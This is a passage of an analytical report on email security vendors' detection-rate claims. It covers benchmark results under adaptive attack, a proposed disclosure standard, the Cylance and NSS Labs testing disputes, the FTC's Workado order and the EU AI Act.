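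| Attack class | Live campaigns stopped | Crafted frauds stopped (of 460) | Adaptive track: originals stopped (of 150) | Adaptive track: stopped under attack (of 150) | New attack after vendor's response (150 fresh frauds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password phishing | 4,310 of 4,352 (99%) | 97% ± 2 | 97% | 78% ± 7 | 93% ± 4 |
| Malware | 612 of 618 (99%) | 98% ± 1 | 98% | 88% ± 5 | 91% ± 5 |
| BEC from an outside address | 31 of 38 (82%) | 85% ± 3 | 85% | 46% ± 8 | 49% ± 8 |
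| Fraud from a hijacked supplier account | 3 of 6 (too few to rate) | 65% ± 4 | 65% | 28% ± 7 | 29% ± 7 |

| Other results | |
|---|---|
| False positives on real business mail | 2 of 78,000, from 2 senders; true rate probably below 1 in 12,000 |
| False-positive ceiling of 1 in 10,000 | Met |
| Legitimate messages that resemble attacks | 14 of 460 blocked or junked (3%) |
| Evasions rejected by blind judges | 31, counted as stopped |
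| Known and disguised test accounts | No clear difference in detection |
| Fixed attacker from last year's edition, BEC | 61% stopped last year, 63% this year |
| Pooled detection rate | Not calculated |

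## What should vendors publish, and what would make them do it?

Vendors can give a better account of their products without waiting for an independent benchmark. They already have most of the information, including the counts behind their advertised detection rates, the dates those counts cover and the settings their customers use. They may not have tested detection under attack, but they could run that test themselves or pay a lab to run it.

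### A minimum disclosure

The table lists what a vendor should publish alongside any detection rate. For each item, the last column gives an invented example of a claim that would be easy to make if the vendor left that item out.

| Item | What the vendor should publish | Misleading claim it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Which threats the product stops, and at what point | "Stops 99.9% of threats", some of them after somebody had clicked |
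| Numerator and denominator | Both counts, and whether they are messages, links, attachments or campaigns | "Stops nearly every attack", when one crude campaign supplied most of the messages |
| Labelling | Who decided which messages were malicious, and how they looked for misses | "We missed almost nothing", when nobody looked |
| Dates | First and last day of the data | "Now blocking 99.9%", from one good month two years ago |
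| Customer mix | Number, size, industry and region of customers, and any other filter they use | "Fewest misses per user", among small companies that attract little fraud |
| Version and settings | Edition, licence, threshold and optional features | "99.9% out of the box", with strict settings that few customers choose |
| False positives | Rate at the same settings, including mail sent to junk | "100% detection", by a filter that blocks one real invoice in fifty |
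| Attack classes | A separate rate for each class | "Protects against payment fraud", on the strength of a pooled rate |
| Automatic and manual catches | Separate counts | "Our AI caught it all", when analysts removed a third by hand |
| Detection under attack | Rates before and after alteration, with what the attacker knew and could spend | "Resists AI-written phishing", when nobody adapted the phishing to the product |
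| Confidence intervals | One for each rate, counting related messages once | "Beats its closest rival", by two messages |
| Known weaknesses | Attacks that the product handles badly or can't inspect | "Complete protection", from a filter that can't open password-protected files |

The row on settings matters even when two products share the same detection engine. AV-Comparatives (2026), a lab that tests antivirus software, notes that when one vendor licenses its engine to another, their products may still produce different numbers of false positives. Possible reasons include different internal settings and different lists of known safe files.

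Proofpoint advises buyers to ask how many detections were automatic and how many were manual, because analysts or sales engineers sometimes flag messages by hand. This is good advice, since a sales engineer may watch a two-week trial far more closely than anybody will watch the product after the sale. But Proofpoint publishes its own claim of 99.999% detection without dates, counts or any account of who labelled the messages.

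### A "99.9%" claim, rewritten

Suppose a vendor advertises that its AI "blocks 99.9% of email threats". Nobody outside the company could show that this was wrong. With invented figures, a checkable version might read as follows:

> Between 1 July and 30 September 2026, Examplemail Filter 8.2 stopped 2,997,000 of 3,000,000 known malicious messages (99.9%) before they reached an inbox. The figures cover 1,150 companies in Europe and North America, most with 100 to 1,000 employees, that used the standard licence, the recommended settings and no other filter. The filter stopped 99.9% of password phishing and 99.9% of malware (both ±0.1 points), 82% of BEC from outside addresses (2,950 of 3,600, ±1 point) and 62.5% of payment fraud from hijacked supplier accounts (250 of 400, ±5 points). These figures count only automatic catches, so the 900 missed messages that analysts later removed by hand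 count as misses. The filter itself labelled the messages it stopped. Analysts checked a random 2,000 of them and found 5 that were legitimate. All 3,000 known misses came from recipients' reports, which analysts confirmed. Recipients report about 30% of the imitation phishing that their companies send them for training. In an independent lab's test, the filter blocked 2 of 78,000 legitimate messages. It stopped 85% (±6 points) of 150 BEC messages in their original form, and 46% (±8 points) after an attacker had used up to 20 practice messages, 10 minutes and $2 to adapt each one. The filter can't open password-protected attachments.

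A reader can now adjust the detection rate to account for attacks that nobody reported. If recipients notice real attacks at the same 30% rate as imitations, 3,000 reports imply about 10,000 attacks that the filter missed. The pooled rate falls only from 99.9% to 99.7%. But if the 30% rate also holds for BEC, the filter missed about 2,170 BEC messages instead of 650, and its detection rate for BEC falls from 82% to 58%.

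### Objections to publishing more

Vendors can reasonably say that some details help attackers. Researchers copied Proofpoint's filter from the scores it wrote into message headers, for example. But a fraudster gains little from knowing that a product stops 46% of adapted BEC messages. The messages that got through would save far more work, so vendors and labs should treat the two kinds of information differently:

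| Public | Only for the vendor and accredited testers |
|---|---|
| Rates, counts and confidence intervals | Altered messages that still get through |
| The attacker's budget and the feedback available | Software and instructions that produced them |
| General techniques, such as QR codes | The exact edits that changed a verdict |
| Weaknesses that customers can guard against in other ways | Weaknesses that the vendor hasn't yet had time to fix |

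An accredited tester here means a lab that an outside body has checked for competence and for safe handling of attack samples.

This division doesn't remove the risk entirely. A company's MX record is public and often shows which gateway it uses, so a fraudster could look for companies that use the gateway with the worst published rate. Those companies would face more attacks for a while, but they are also the customers who most need to know the rate, since they could add a second filter or start confirming payment requests by phone.

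AV-Comparatives already keeps attack details private, but it doesn't publish failures either. In its *Anti-Tampering Certification Test*, the lab tried to tamper with several security products, and only four passed. It sensibly told the other vendors how the testers had succeeded, but it published reports only for the products that passed. AV-Comparatives' *Press Releases* describe the same practice for a 2026 test of protection against password theft. A lab could just as safely name the products that failed and keep the method private.

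Another objection is that products change every week, so any published rate is out of date. That is also true of the advertised 99.9%. Microsoft planned quarterly updates from its first benchmark onward, so a large vendor can evidently report on a changing product. If a filter's robustness changed so much in three months that the old figure was useless, customers would want to know that too.

According to Proofpoint, some vendors count messages while others count links or attachments. Their rates are hard to compare without an explanation of what was counted, which is a reason to publish the counts and definitions.

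Customers' mail is private, but the disclosure needs only totals. Microsoft says it aggregated and anonymised the data in its benchmark. Even totals can reveal too much when a group is very small. If a vendor reported three hijacked-supplier frauds among hospitals in one small country, people might guess who the victims were, so the vendor should merge any group with only a few customers into a larger one.

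The objection with the most force is commercial. A vendor that counts strictly will look worse than one that doesn't.

### Why vendors stay silent

In theory, competition could force disclosure through a process economists call unravelling. Suppose four products stop 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of adapted attacks, and none of their makers publishes the figure. Buyers who know this range but not which product is which will assume the average, 50%, for each, so the maker of the best product gains by publishing. The average for the remaining three is then 40%, which gives the maker of the 60% product a reason to publish. This continues until only the maker of the worst product hasn't published, and buyers can infer its figure.

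This kind of disclosure hasn't happened in email security, probably because buyers can't tell whether a vendor that publishes nothing has a bad result or no result. A rival can also publish a different, more flattering number. "80% under attack" looks poor beside "99.9% of threats blocked", even if the rival's product would stop only 20% of the same attacks. A vendor may even prefer not to run the test, since a bad internal result could become evidence that its advertising misled people.

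Labs also have reasons to be cautious, because many depend on vendors for money or cooperation, and a vendor can sue. In 2019 the testing firm NSS Labs began hiding the names of low-scoring vendors, according to TechTarget's *NSS Labs drops antitrust suit against AMTSO, Symantec and ESET*. Its chief executive called the approach "promote, not demote". By then the firm had spent two years in legal disputes with vendors, though he didn't give that as the reason for the change.

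### Licence terms and the Cylance dispute

A product's software licence may restrict outside testing or forbid publishing the results. The best-known disputes over such terms involve antivirus software. Most accounts come from the companies involved, which contradict one another.

Cylance sold an antivirus product based on machine learning and toured with a demonstration in which the product beat its rivals. Sophos' *Thoughts on comparative testing* (2016) describes a demonstration in Las Vegas where a customer noticed that Cylance had switched off default protections in the Sophos product. Sophos says its product won once Cylance restored them. Sophos then obtained Cylance's product through a reseller, ran its own comparison and posted a video of the results.

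According to Sophos, Cylance contacted the reseller about licence compliance and threatened "retribution" unless the video came down. Sophos removed it because the reseller feared a lawsuit, so Cylance didn't have to persuade a court or show that the results were wrong. Sophos also complained that Cylance's demonstrations broke rivals' end-user licences, which suggests that other vendors' licences restricted comparisons too.

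Cylance's *The Hidden Cost of ‘Pay-to-Play’ AV Testing* (2016) criticizes tests commissioned by Symantec, a rival. It says AV-Comparatives used a pirated copy of Cylance's product that was almost a year old, badly configured and cut off from its cloud console. It also accuses some labs of letting vendors choose the malware, or of selling them editorial rights over reports. If the description of the copy is accurate, the test was unfair to Cylance, though Cylance still quoted its good scores of 100% on 500 common malware samples and 98% on 50 malicious websites.

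Cylance encouraged customers to run their own tests, but this caused another dispute. In 2017 an engineer tested several products on 48 files that Cylance had supplied. Cylance's product flagged all of them, and the other products flagged fewer. SecurityWeek's *Cylance Battles Malware Testing Industry* reports that nine of the files looked harmless and that later checks found malware in only two of them. Cylance said that it altered known malware with packers, which compress or scramble files, and that this sometimes broke the malware. It denied supplying harmless files on purpose.

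SecurityWeek put Cylance's false-positive rate at about 14.5%, or 7 of 48 files. The rate is usually defined as the share of harmless files that are flagged, which here was 100%, because the product flagged all seven. If the other 41 files were malicious, a rival that judged every file correctly would have appeared to detect only 85% of the malware. Whether or not Cylance meant to mislead anyone, a vendor that supplies both the product and the test files can produce a perfect score even when the product misclassifies some of the files.

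### NSS Labs against the vendors

In 2017 CrowdStrike asked a US court to stop NSS Labs from publishing a report that gave its Falcon product a "caution" rating. CrowdStrike argued that the test was faulty and incomplete, but the judge refused the request and NSS Labs published the report, according to TechTarget. Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* says that NSS Labs continued to test Falcon publicly, using software it had bought through a reseller.

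In September 2018 NSS Labs sued CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and AMTSO under antitrust law. It accused them of conspiring to boycott it, and accused the vendors of using restrictive licences to stop it from legally buying products for public tests. Competition Policy International's *NSS Labs files antitrust suit against multiple cybersecurity vendors* also reports an allegation that the defendants threatened not to do business with testers who voted against AMTSO's standard. NSS Labs objected to the standard too, arguing that giving vendors notice of how a lab would test their products was like giving them the answers.

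CrowdStrike settled in May 2019. The terms were confidential, but NSS Labs retracted its Falcon results, admitted they were incomplete and apologised. The judge dismissed the claims against the other defendants in August but allowed NSS Labs to amend them. According to *Ruling Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against AMTSO*, by AMTSO's law firm, Schwabe, the court noted that the standard was voluntary. The court also found that NSS Labs had not adequately alleged market power or the kind of harm that antitrust law covers.

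According to Symantec's lawyers (Wilson Sonsini, 2019), NSS Labs filed an amended complaint in October, and the defendants again asked the court to dismiss it. On 3 December NSS Labs withdrew the case "without prejudice" (NSS Labs, 2019), which left it free to sue again.

The case therefore ended before trial, and it didn't settle whether a vendor may use its licence to keep a lab from testing its product. The retraction also supports vendors' fair concern that a bad test can damage a good product's reputation. A reasonable licence would let anyone publish results if they named the version, settings and method and gave the vendor two weeks to reply. The vendor could then dispute a bad test, but it couldn't block publication.

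### Advertising law and the Workado case

US law already prohibits deceptive advertising, and in 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applied that law to claims about a classifier's accuracy. Workado sold the classifier as a way to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. Buyers of email filters would recognize the problem, although the tool isn't a security product.

Workado claimed its model was more than 98% accurate across all types of AI-generated text. The Federal Trade Commission's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) says that the company had trained or fine-tuned the model to classify only academic writing, while its customers mostly submitted marketing text. On non-academic text, the model was about 53% accurate, barely better than chance. The FTC alleged that the 98% claim was false, misleading or unsupported when Workado made it.

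The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) approved the final order against Workado 3–0, on 28 August 2025 according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* (2025). Workado may not advertise the effectiveness of an AI-content detector unless the claim isn't misleading and the company has "competent and reliable evidence" for it when making the claim. According to the FTC's announcement, Workado must also keep that evidence, email its customers about the settlement and file compliance reports. The proposed version of the order required evidence sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness". It also required Workado to describe the evidence on its website within a day of making a claim, which is close to the disclosure proposed above.

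This precedent is useful but limited. The order is a settlement that binds only Workado, and no court tested the allegations. An email vendor's 99.9% claim may also be harder to challenge, because the vendor may have records that support it for bulk phishing. A regulator would have to argue that customers took the claim to cover targeted fraud too. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) observes that the standards of evidence for AI performance claims are still developing.

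Advertising law also covers only what a company claims. A vendor that never mentions attackers who adapt doesn't have to produce evidence about them, so stricter enforcement could lead vendors to say less.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring robustness. High-risk AI systems must achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, makers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use and, where appropriate, take measures against "adversarial examples or model evasion". But they must declare levels only for accuracy, so a maker could meet this duty by giving a detection rate on ordinary data, without publishing the rate under attack.

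Article 15 doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Most systems on the market by those dates will be exempt unless their makers significantly change the design.

An ordinary email filter almost certainly falls outside Article 15. If it were covered, it would most likely be as a "safety component" of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. But under recital 55 of the Act (reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*), components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists AI that monitors an energy grid's networks for intrusions as an example of what is out of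 scope.

Some doubt remains because the Commission doesn't mention email filters, and its May 2026 guidelines on high-risk classification are a draft. Recitals also guide the interpretation of a law but aren't binding. A product that did more than security, such as rating employees' performance, would need a separate assessment.

### Certification and purchasing

Testing labs could give awards only to vendors that agree before the test to let the lab publish the result, good or bad. Virus Bulletin already bars vendors from withdrawing from its add-on test once an official test period starts. The lab would also have to publish the attacker's budget and the results for each class, since AMTSO's standard governs how a lab behaves but not how hard its test is. Vendors could still decline to take part, so this would work only if buyers care about the award.

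Buyers have a more direct lever, because they can refuse to sign. A contract could require that:

- the vendor completes the disclosure table before the sale and updates it every quarter;
- the buyer may test the product and publish the results;
- the buyer can export a record of each detection, with the sender, recipient, subject, message ID and times of delivery and detection;
- the record separates automatic catches from manual ones;
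- a lab of the buyer's choice tests detection under attack once a year.

Proofpoint itself tells buyers to insist on the exportable records and the separate counts during a trial, so it would struggle to justify leaving them out of a contract. A contract could also promise a refund if detection fell below a stated level. But that would give the vendor a reason to label fewer missed messages as malicious, so someone else would need to label them.

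A small company can't negotiate terms like these with Microsoft, but a government or a group of large buyers could. If it required every bidder to publish the same table by the same date, no vendor would be at a disadvantage for going first.
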